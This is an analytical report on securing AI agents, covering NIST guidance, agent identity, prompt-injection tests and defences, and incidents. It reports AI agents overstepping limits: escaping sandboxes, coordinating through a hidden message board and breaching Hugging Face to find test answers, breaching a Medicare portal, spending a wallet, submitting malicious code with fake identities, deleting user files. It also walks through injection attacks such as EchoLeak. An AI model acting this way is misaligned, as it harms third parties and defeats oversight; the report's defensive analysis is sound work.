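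The same session discussed a phrase in the draft Cyber AI Profile. The draft goes through the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, such as managing identities and credentials, and lists considerations for AI under each. Where the drafters had found nothing specific to AI, they wrote "Standard cybersecurity practices apply." Some readers found this ambiguous. Others pointed out that it might conflict with regulations, or that organisations might already define standard practice differently. NIST offered three definitions:

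| Candidate definition | What the drafters found | What it means for the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Current wording | No unique considerations | Its existing security programme is sufficient for AI systems |
| Wording that extends safeguards | No AI-specific considerations identified | It should still apply relevant safeguards to AI components, their connections, and their outputs and actions |
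| Wording that NIST prefers | No AI-specific considerations identified | Its existing programme is sufficient for AI systems, within the context of acceptable risk |

NIST's preferred wording rests on the doubtful inference that a company's existing security programme is sufficient because the drafters identified nothing special about AI. The inference would hold only if someone had checked that the mechanism behind each control still works. The wording that extends safeguards is safer because it calls for protecting the AI components without implying that existing measures are enough. NIST's preferred wording is shorter, and its mention of acceptable risk leaves organisations some room for judgement, but a busy reader could take it as permission to do nothing.

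NIST also suggested changing the phrase. One possible replacement, "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", is clumsy but more accurate because it describes what the drafters found.

Another proposal was to label each outcome by how much its AI considerations differ from traditional ones, which would have been close to an official judgement of what carries over. NIST preferred to drop priority labels, partly because AI changes quickly and could make them outdated. A sample row suggests that the proposed labels would also have been hard to assign. It gave the label "Minimal" to managing the identities and credentials of AI systems, although NIST was running a separate project on that subject that had many open questions.

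### Where the incident process fails

Security teams usually handle an incident in a standard cycle: they prepare, detect and analyse the problem, contain it and recover, then review what happened. At the May workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity rejected both the view that existing plans already cover AI and the view that organisations should start again. According to NIST's summary, Lambros would keep the cycle but sees a particular failure in each part of it:

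- **Detection.** The signs of an attack move into the model's reasoning, which conventional monitoring wasn't designed to examine.
- **Containment.** Responders are used to isolating part of a network. With an agent, they have to restrict what it has permission to do.
- **Recovery.** Installing corrected software isn't enough, because the organisation also has to produce evidence that the system is under proper governance.
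- **Forensics.** Investigators can't reconstruct what happened unless the organisation captured what they need to reproduce it before the incident.

Saul, from AWS, took the more conservative view that incident response for AI is "not a new discipline" and that the same planning cycle applies to new assets and new kinds of failure. But he acknowledged that some of these failures have no equivalent in traditional computing and that containment becomes harder. A team may have to choose between stopping an agent halfway through a task, returning to an older model, and cutting off a knowledge base that other systems need. Perry was more sceptical of traditional methods, arguing that they weren't designed for AI infrastructure.

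The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Lambros and Saul both keep the old cycle and want organisations to collect more information before anything goes wrong. That would also help with the missing logs that worry Perry. All three work for companies that sell security products or services, so none of them is a disinterested judge of how much extra preparation customers need.

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA similarly builds on NIST's existing incident guidance and adds practices for agents, such as checking that the monitoring tools themselves work and strengthening containment before an agent resumes. It also defines an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that get around its operator's limits without being directed to by the operator or an attacker. Conventional responders look for an intruder to shut out, but this kind of incident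 has none, so changing passwords and restoring a backup may leave the cause in place.

### What accounts an agent should have

Agent identity is the hardest case because several other controls depend on it. If an agent shares an account with an employee, the company can't give the agent narrow permissions or tell its actions apart from the employee's.

Fisher and Galluzzo describe shortcuts people take to get an agent working quickly. Some give it their own login, so other systems can't distinguish the agent from the person. Others give it a long-lived key, a secret string that lets software use a service. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs. These are old mistakes, and Fisher and Galluzzo recommend an established remedy. An agent should have its own identity and credentials, linked to the person it works for, with narrow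 permissions that expire soon.

In practice, this could work as follows:

1. An employee named Priya asks an agent to find last month's invoices.
2. The agent proves its own identity to the company's authorisation server.
3. The server checks what Priya and the company allow, then issues a token (a digital pass) for reading the invoices folder during the next ten minutes.
4. The file server checks the token with every request and refuses access to other folders.
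5. The log records that the agent opened the files on Priya's behalf.

An ordinary token works for anyone who presents it. The Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession protocol ties the token to a cryptographic key, so a thief needs both. This gives agents some of the protection that multi-factor authentication gives people. In September, NIST completed separate guidelines on protecting tokens (NIST, 2026).

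Deciding what the token should allow is harder. A conventional payroll program makes much the same requests every month, so an administrator can list them in advance. An agent preparing for an audit may need files that nobody anticipated. If its permissions are too narrow, it can't finish the job, but broad permissions restore the original risk. Fisher and Galluzzo also warn that an agent with strictly limited access may exploit flaws or find forgotten credentials to gain more. Newer specifications let software request more specific permissions than a broad category of access, but somebody still has to decide whether to grant them.

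Several commenters on the post thought that identity was only part of the answer. "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission," one wrote. Another observed that an agent can end up working outside its original purpose by changing tools or passing work to other agents, even when each authorisation is valid. These objections are correct and justify adding other controls, but they don't justify letting agents share employees' accounts, because stopping a shared account would also lock out the employee.

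Consumer services have less control. An online shop can't easily make a customer's agent identify itself, especially if the customer has given it a password. According to Fisher and Galluzzo, the FIDO standards body is looking at credentials that would link an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage.

NIST has not settled the details either. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how organisations should issue and revoke its keys. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the blog post *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity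 Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), followed on 27 October. According to the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE still invites comments on a rolling basis.

Giving agents their own accounts is good advice that organisations can follow before a standard is finished. But Fisher and Galluzzo give no measurements of how much it reduces harm, so the support for it comes from reasoning about how separate accounts limit harm and from experience with other software.

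### An email assistant with access to company files

Suppose Priya works in a finance department and has an AI assistant that summarises her email, finds files and drafts replies. A stranger posing as a supplier sends her a message with hidden instructions for the assistant to send the company's salary spreadsheet to an outside address, and to report in its summary that the supplier has new bank details.

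In the quickest setup, the assistant uses Priya's login and can open every file she can. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help, because Priya completed it that morning. The firewall lets the message in because the company needs to receive email. If the model follows the instructions in it, the spreadsheet leaves the company and the log lists Priya as the sender.

Now suppose the company gives the assistant its own account, which can read Priya's inbox and the supplier contracts but not payroll. The assistant can write drafts, but the mail server won't send anything outside the company until Priya has reviewed and approved the address and attachment. The assistant can't connect to outside websites, its tokens expire after ten minutes, and the company stores its prompts.

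| Possible harm | Older control that limits it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The salary spreadsheet leaks | No access to payroll files | A copy that someone saved among the contracts |
| A supplier contract leaks | Approval of outside mail, and limits on outgoing connections | Priya may approve without reading |
| The assistant deletes contracts | Read-only access | Deletion through a flaw in the file server |
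| A thief uses the assistant's token | Narrow permissions and a short lifetime | Up to ten minutes of access to the inbox and contracts |
| Investigators blame Priya | A separate account, and stored prompts | Uncertainty about why the model obeyed |
| The summary contains false bank details | None of the controls on the assistant | Priya may pay the attacker |

These controls greatly reduce the damage from theft and deletion, even if the model is no better at resisting the attack. They don't prevent the false summary, because the assistant can produce it with only the access it needs to read Priya's email and tell her what it contains.

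The best protection against the false bank details is an old finance department rule that Priya should phone the supplier, on a number the company already has on file, before changing the account number. The attacker doesn't control that call, which is also why the rule worked against forged letters.

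## What laboratory tests show about AI-specific controls

The controls around Priya's email assistant limit the damage when a planted instruction works. Developers also use AI-specific controls to stop such instructions from working. They train models to ignore instructions in outside text and place filters before and after the model to catch malicious text. Some design the whole system so that outside text can influence very little.

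Researchers have tested these controls extensively, mostly by measuring how often attacks succeed. Attacks on the same defence can succeed 2% of the time in one test and 96% in another, so a success rate means little without the details of the test.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

The test that takes the least effort runs a list of known attacks against a defence and counts the successes. It is easy to repeat, and everyone can use the same list. But published lists mostly contain attacks that worked on older models, and developers can read them too. If a developer trains a model on 900 of 1,000 published attacks and none of the other 100 succeed, this shows only that the model resists attacks much like the ones in its training. An attacker whose first message fails will deliberately write a different one, so the usual assumption in machine learning, that future cases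 will resemble past ones, does not hold here.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025 by NIST's AI centre, CAISI, describes a test with AgentDojo, a public test suite from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo has four simulated environments, including an office and a bank. In each scenario, an agent works on an ordinary task and encounters planted instructions to do something harmful. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks.

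The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks for the same model, using a random selection of the office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the testers hadn't designed them for those. A buyer who saw only the first result would have greatly overestimated the model's security.

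### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its own rules. For each defence, they chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. They had several automated methods that improve an attack step by step, and they also ran a competition with more than 500 participants.

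| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text with special symbols | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt tuned to prevent harmful answers | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Train the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
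| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret test task | 100% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers, for example, reported 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues also got rates as low as 1% when they ran the fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. So the low rates were real, but they came from a much easier test.

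Automated attacks aren't a sufficient test either. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

These rates don't estimate how often a criminal would succeed, because the researchers assumed plenty of computing power and, when attacking the filters, gave their program the filter's confidence score after each attempt. They also used different tests for different defences, so the 71% figure doesn't show that PIGuard is the best of the twelve. The study does refute the claim that these defences are robust, since one reliable attack is enough to do so, just as Herley argues for claims that a security measure is sufficient.

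### What better training and filters achieve

Developers have since made their training more demanding. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (May 2025), an early account of this approach by a large developer, describes adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against successive versions of its model. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Similar training had already worked in image recognition when developers kept generating new attacks during it, but only against the kinds of attack they used.

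Training agents on more attacks doesn't necessarily make them more secure. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which it left them easier to hijack. A large collection may consist mostly of one attack in slightly different words, so its size is a poor guide to what a model has learned to resist.

The most favourable figures for filters and similar safeguards come from a developer's tests of its own product. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each of its simulated browser environments. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Older safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, but improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Across the four models tested, the improved safeguards stopped 80% to 86% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

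That is a useful reduction, and Nasr and colleagues also think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. But a stricter filter blocks more legitimate text. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 messages, ten of which contain planted instructions. A filter that catches 90% of the planted instructions and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages raises nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Employees who handle those alarms may soon ask for a looser filter.

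### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still be a serious problem if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. After 459 attempts it reaches 99%.

In real tests, the success rate usually rises more slowly with repeated attempts. When CAISI tried each of five harmful tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from security company Gray Swan for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the screen.

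| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Gray Swan, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Gray Swan, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |

The formula overestimates the risk here because an average hides differences between targets. For example, attacks on 100 assistants might succeed 1% of the time on average. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success against every assistant, 100 attempts on each will break about 63 of them. If attempts always succeed against one assistant and never against the other 99, the average is still 1%, but the same number of attempts will break only one. CAISI's 80% would result if four of the five tasks eventually succeeded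 and the fifth never did.

Repetition can also be more dangerous than the formula suggests, because an attacker may learn from each failure. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after every failed attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 99.8%. A defender can learn too, and may block a sender after the third suspicious message.

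Buyers will find a rate hard to use unless the developer says how many attempts it covers. Safeguards can look more or less effective depending on whether a test counts individual attacks or breaches after repeated attempts. They lowered the breach rate for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, preventing only about a quarter of the eventual breaches. In the separate browser test of Opus 4.5, which counted individual attacks, the improved safeguards stopped more than 80%. The setting also matters, since all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards.

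### Public competitions

In red-teaming competitions, outsiders attack a system with its owner's permission, often for prizes. These competitions come closer to real conditions than tests that use a fixed list of attacks, because participants choose their own methods and change the ones that fail.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a red-teaming competition that AISI and several AI companies sponsored from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants attacked anonymous agents that ran on 22 models and had simulated tools. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 (roughly 3%) succeeded.

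A later Gray Swan competition focused on indirect prompt injection. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models and broke every model at least once. With that many attempts, even a model that rarely fails would probably be broken. If the attempts were split evenly, each model faced about 19,000, and a model that each attempt had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking would have had an 85% chance of failing at least once.

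Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others. The more capable models weren't consistently more secure, so a buyer can't use general ability as a guide to security. Attacks that worked on more resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones, but not the other way round. A test built from attacks on less resistant models may therefore make a more resistant model look more secure than it is.

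Gray Swan has turned the competition into a series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week contest with large prizes against agents as companies sell them. This change is worthwhile because a product's permissions and approval steps can stop an attack that fools the model, and a test of the model alone would not show this.

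### The figures in the 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. The cards now contain much more about prompt injection than they did in 2024, but they mostly report different things:

| Model and date | Test | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
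| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Anthropic's browser test | Success across 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark | Success within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's own automated attacks | Success per query | 0.21% |

The Claude figures come from the system card for Opus 5, as reported by The Decoder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the newer model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in the card. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

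The 0% result for browsers comes from 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, it is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios are independent and typical of real use. It also covers only the attacks that Anthropic tried.

Astra's measured improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, depends heavily on who designed the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of the company's own automated indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions, the failure rate within 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

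The 15 attempts explain only part of this gap. If Astra failed 0.21% of the time on each of 15 independent attempts, it would fail at least once about 3.1% of the time, well below 8.5%. A likely reason for the rest of the gap is that OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train and to test the model, while the competition's participants devised their own attacks.

The two Gray Swan rows are the closest to a fair comparison in the cards, and the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Astra may well be real. But they don't establish that Claude Opus 5 is four times as secure. Gray Swan keeps adding rounds, so two benchmarks with the same name can contain different attacks. OpenAI's figure is also for a version with safeguards switched on, and the comparison would need the same setting for both models.

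Both results also come from attacks written beforehand, so they share some of the weaknesses of any fixed test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper on the earlier competition, describes a benchmark of 2,679 attacks taken from successful entries, with up to nine for each combination of model and harmful behaviour. A newer model mostly faces attacks written for other models. The organisers also gave the participating companies the attacks on their own models, which is good for security but makes later scores on similar attacks less informative.

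Google's models are harder to assess. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers and found no published prompt injection test for the Gemini 3 series, although Google DeepMind clearly runs such tests. The security company PromptArmor describes its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only known one with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model may be unusually resistant, or the other benchmarks may have used attacks that were too old or too weak. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in its benchmark finding what others miss.

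### Designs that don't rely on the model

These results all measure how often attacks on a model succeed. The alternative is to design the system so that a successful attack on the model does much less harm. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes the best-known example, CaMeL.

Suppose Priya asks her assistant to find the delivery date in a supplier's latest email and put it in her calendar. With CaMeL, it would work roughly like this:

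1. A first model sees Priya's request but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch the email, find the date, create a calendar entry.
2. Ordinary software runs the program one step at a time.
3. A second model reads the email and returns the date. This model has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
4. The software labels each piece of data with its source and with who may see it.
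5. Before every action, the software checks the labels against a security policy. It might refuse, for example, to send anything from the payroll folder to an outside address.

This restores much of the safety of a parameterised query, because the program exists before the untrusted text arrives and the text can't add a step to it. If the email completely fools the second model, Priya gets a wrong date in her calendar, but the salary spreadsheet stays where it is.

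The guarantee is that outside text can't change the planned steps or cause data to be sent where the policy forbids, however clever the attack is and however many times the attacker tries. This assumes that Priya's own request is trustworthy, that the labels and policies are correct, and that the software running the program has no serious flaws. As with the CompCert compiler, the proof doesn't cover the parts it assumes are correct, and mistakes there could still let an attack succeed.

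CaMeL also does not stop some attacks. A false statement in a summary breaks no rule about data, so the supplier's fake bank details would still reach Priya. Some information could leak indirectly, for instance through the number of times the program repeats a step. And if the policy requires Priya to approve too many actions, she may stop reading the requests.

The protection makes agents moderately less useful. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. It used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive. Someone also has to write the policies. The hardest tasks are those in which the plan depends on the outside text, such as "do whatever is on the list Tom sent me". The system can complete such a task only by letting Tom's email choose the next action, which removes the protection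 for that task.

This trade-off seems worthwhile for a company that wants an assistant to process invoices predictably. It is less attractive for a general-purpose agent, whose main appeal is that nobody has to plan its work. Five of the people who broke the 12 defences had also worked on CaMeL, so an adaptive test by researchers with no stake in the design would be valuable.

### How far the results apply to real attackers

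Laboratory results can exaggerate the danger. Testers often know how a defence works and see at once whether an attack succeeded. A criminal who plants text on a web page may never learn which agents read it or why the attack failed. Many criminals will use a stolen password instead if that is easier. Some tests leave out the permissions, filters and approval steps that a deployed product would have.

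Test results can also understate the risk. A competition lasts a few weeks and its participants have other things to do, while a criminal group that expects to steal a million dollars can spend months on one company. The group can buy the product that company uses and practise attacking it in private. Testers also choose which harmful actions to look for, and a real attacker may want something that isn't on their list.

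The figures also go out of date quickly. CAISI's 81% is for a model from October 2024 and doesn't show how often an attack would succeed against a model from late 2026. Between 28 May and 22 September 2026, Anthropic published system cards for three successive Opus models. The Gray Swan rate fell from 5.5% for the first, Opus 4.8, to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. A customer who spends three months on a careful evaluation may well find that the supplier no longer recommends the model. The finding that adaptive attacks do much better than fixed ones has lasted longer because it depends on how attackers behave, not on any one model.

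### Which requirements the tests support

The tests are good evidence for rules that require testing before release, provided that testers can adapt their attacks and retest when the model or its tools change. A fixed question bank, such as the one in China's standard, is still useful for detecting when a new version is worse than the last.

If ETSI's requirement that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks" means resisting every attack, none of these models has been shown to meet it. A testable version might require a provider to show, for example, that adaptive attackers succeed in no more than 2% of scenarios within 15 attempts. Setting the threshold would still require judgement, and a payment agent would need a stricter one than an assistant that recommends films.

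Requiring filters and attack-resistant models is reasonable if other controls are also in place. The evidence is stronger for rules that limit an agent's permissions, keep outside text away from important decisions, and require approval for actions that are hard to undo. Some of this evidence is indirect: attacks on models keep succeeding, so the limits have to be enforced outside the model. CaMeL shows directly that such limits can hold while the agent still completes most of its tasks.

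A supplier's low attack success rate is not enough reason to drop the approval step for payments. Opus 5's 2.0% is an average over many harmful actions, some of which may be much easier to trigger than others. Before giving an agent access to a bank account, a company needs the rate for unauthorised payments, measured with its own tools and permissions.

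## What experience with deployed systems shows

Companies have connected AI assistants to their staff's email and files since about 2023. Thieves have attacked some of these systems, and agents have caused damage without any attacker involved. These incidents are much better evidence of which attacks people actually carry out than of which controls prevent them.

### Demonstrated flaws and exploited ones

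In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and documents. The flaw has the number CVE-2025-32711, and the attack worked roughly like this:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message contains instructions for Copilot, but they read as if they were for the employee, which gets them past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions.
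2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot searches the mailbox and picks up the attacker's message along with the genuine ones.
3. The instructions tell Copilot to take the most sensitive information it has found and add it to the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically and so sends the information out. Microsoft blocked unapproved addresses, but the researchers found a way through an approved one belonging to Microsoft Teams.

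EchoLeak required no click from the employee. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that it had affected no customers, so EchoLeak counts as a demonstration against a real product. Microsoft's statement is only moderately reassuring, because a customer would have had little chance of noticing such a theft.

Criminals have attacked other AI products, often through weaknesses that have little to do with AI. Langflow, a tool for building agents, let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without logging in, and CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025. That August, thieves used stolen access tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot, to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google estimated that the theft affected more than 700 organisations. Old rules about checking logins and protecting tokens cover both cases.

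One of the clearest cases of exploited prompt injection involved Cline, a coding assistant, in February 2026. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports from the public, and the agent could run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could hijack the agent through the title of a bug report and then obtain the keys for publishing Cline's software. According to Khan, somebody else found his demonstration and used it. An altered version of Cline, which installed an unrelated agent on users' computers, was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. The damage was modest, but an attacker could have used the same method to distribute something far more harmful. Under the ordinary principle of least privilege, an agent that reads strangers' messages shouldn't have access to publishing keys.

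People also plant instructions in public documents. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers, from 14 institutions, with hidden text telling AI reviewers to praise the work. Such counts show that people try this, but not how often AI assistants follow the instructions.

### AI in the yearly breach reports

Annual breach reports tend to cover attacks on AI systems alongside attacks that use AI. In its 2025 threat report, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, quoted an estimate that AI-supported phishing made up more than 80% of social engineering by early that year. That figure is about criminals using AI to write their emails, and no control on a company's own assistant would change it.

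IBM's 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach Report* covers 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% didn't know whether one had occurred. Among the 13%, 97% said they lacked proper access controls for AI.

The 97% figure does not show whether access controls prevent AI breaches, because it has no comparison group. If 97% of the organisations without an AI breach also lacked the controls, the controls made no visible difference. If the figure for those organisations was 90%, the odds of an AI breach were about 3.6 times as high without the controls. Either is possible, because few companies had such controls at the time. The numbers are also small. Of the 600 organisations, 13%, or 78, had an AI breach, and only about two of those had the controls.

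### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented incident of 2026 began in a test. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit flaws in software. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were not supposed to reach the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence:

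- **May.** During training, agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another in the service that supplied their sandboxes with software. They also found a way to make this service fetch pages from the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security response didn't know how significant it was.
- **4 to 8 July.** The agents overloaded the service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it and the tests resumed, but by 8 July the agents had regained both their message board and their internet access.
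- **10 to 12 July.** One agent found 14 Hugging Face access keys that users had left exposed online. Agents then used keys of this kind, along with previously unknown flaws, to take control of Hugging Face servers.
- **19 July.** An alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to the agents. It informed Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

The agents were mostly looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the agents involved already had the answer they needed for their task, but they had read online that the grader required more, which wasn't true of OpenAI's version.

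Three kinds of cause combined in this incident. The first was ordinary security failures, in the form of exposed keys and software flaws. The second was that the agents attacked another company without being told to. The third resembled prompt injection, except that the message came from a fellow agent instead of an attacker. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on a real company's system, then read a "GO" message from another agent and went ahead.

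This is an awkward case for the advice to enforce limits with ordinary software outside the model, because OpenAI had done so. The software around the sandbox had flaws that nobody knew about, and the agents found them. The advice still seems right, since relying on the agents' restraint would have been worse, but a company has to keep monitoring such limits after setting them. ETSI's standard requires operators to keep logs and only recommends analysing them, which looks too lenient for agents this capable. Most of the published rules also concern systems that customers use, whereas this was a developer's internal test.

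### The Medicare portal and other cases from OpenAI

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents ignoring instructions or doing things their developers hadn't authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. It reasoned that it could use the wallet because it had found the details in public, and later described the funds as "effectively abandoned".

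The case with the most complete public record is the breach of Australia's Medicare Statistics portal. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to the portal, where it reached public and non-public files, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Emails published by the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, allow a timeline:

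| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency's public address for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |

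The flaw was of an old kind. The portal's server would carry out instructions that anyone sent through its public form, without an account or password. A human intruder could have used the same flaw, and following long-standing rules on input checks and security testing should have caught it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

The delays are harder to match to a rule. OpenAI found the incident only by reviewing billions of past runs, then took about four weeks to tell the agency. The agency follows the usual advice to accept vulnerability reports, and OpenAI emailed the correct kind of address, but the agency still took a day and a half to open the email. Advice to have a reporting address is not much use without a rule on how quickly someone must read the reports.

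OpenAI's published cases mostly come from training and testing, where it often omits the safeguards that customers get. They show what agents can do when connected to real systems, but not how often ChatGPT users encounter such behavior. There are also reports of harm in ordinary use. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted customers' files and whole databases without their consent. Read-only access or a tested backup would have helped, but better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have, because no attacker was involved.

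### The British test that reached real people

In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, while comparing two simulated networks that it uses to test agents' hacking ability. Unlike OpenAI, it had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst sequence, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer refused. AISI's monitoring detected traffic through Tor, an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

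AISI published the number of runs, so readers can calculate rates, which is unusual. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates don't show how the products that customers use behave, because the filters were off and some task instructions wrongly implied that there was no legitimate solution. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and reused.

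The main cause was an agent acting without being told to, but an ordinary decision about network access contributed. Restricting outgoing connections is old advice, and AISI already did it in its other tests. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also judged its model's behaviour severe.

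### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, as Abdullahi reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). The agents got in through flaws in third-party sales and administrative software. Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026) lists salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages among the data they reached. Anthropic said that its model weights, source code and customers' conversations with Claude remained safe. It also said that it had noticed some of the activity and blocked Cathedral's access the same day.

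This incident is an example of attackers using AI. It provides almost no evidence about attacks on AI systems, although both sides are AI companies. People directed the agents, and the target was business software that a bank or a hospital might use. The relevant rules, checking suppliers and limiting what their software can reach, are not new.

| Incident | Ordinary failure | Uninstructed agent? | Existing rule that applied |
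|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Publishing keys within an agent's reach | No, an attacker hijacked it | Least privilege |
| Hugging Face | Exposed keys and unknown flaws | Yes | Isolation and monitoring |
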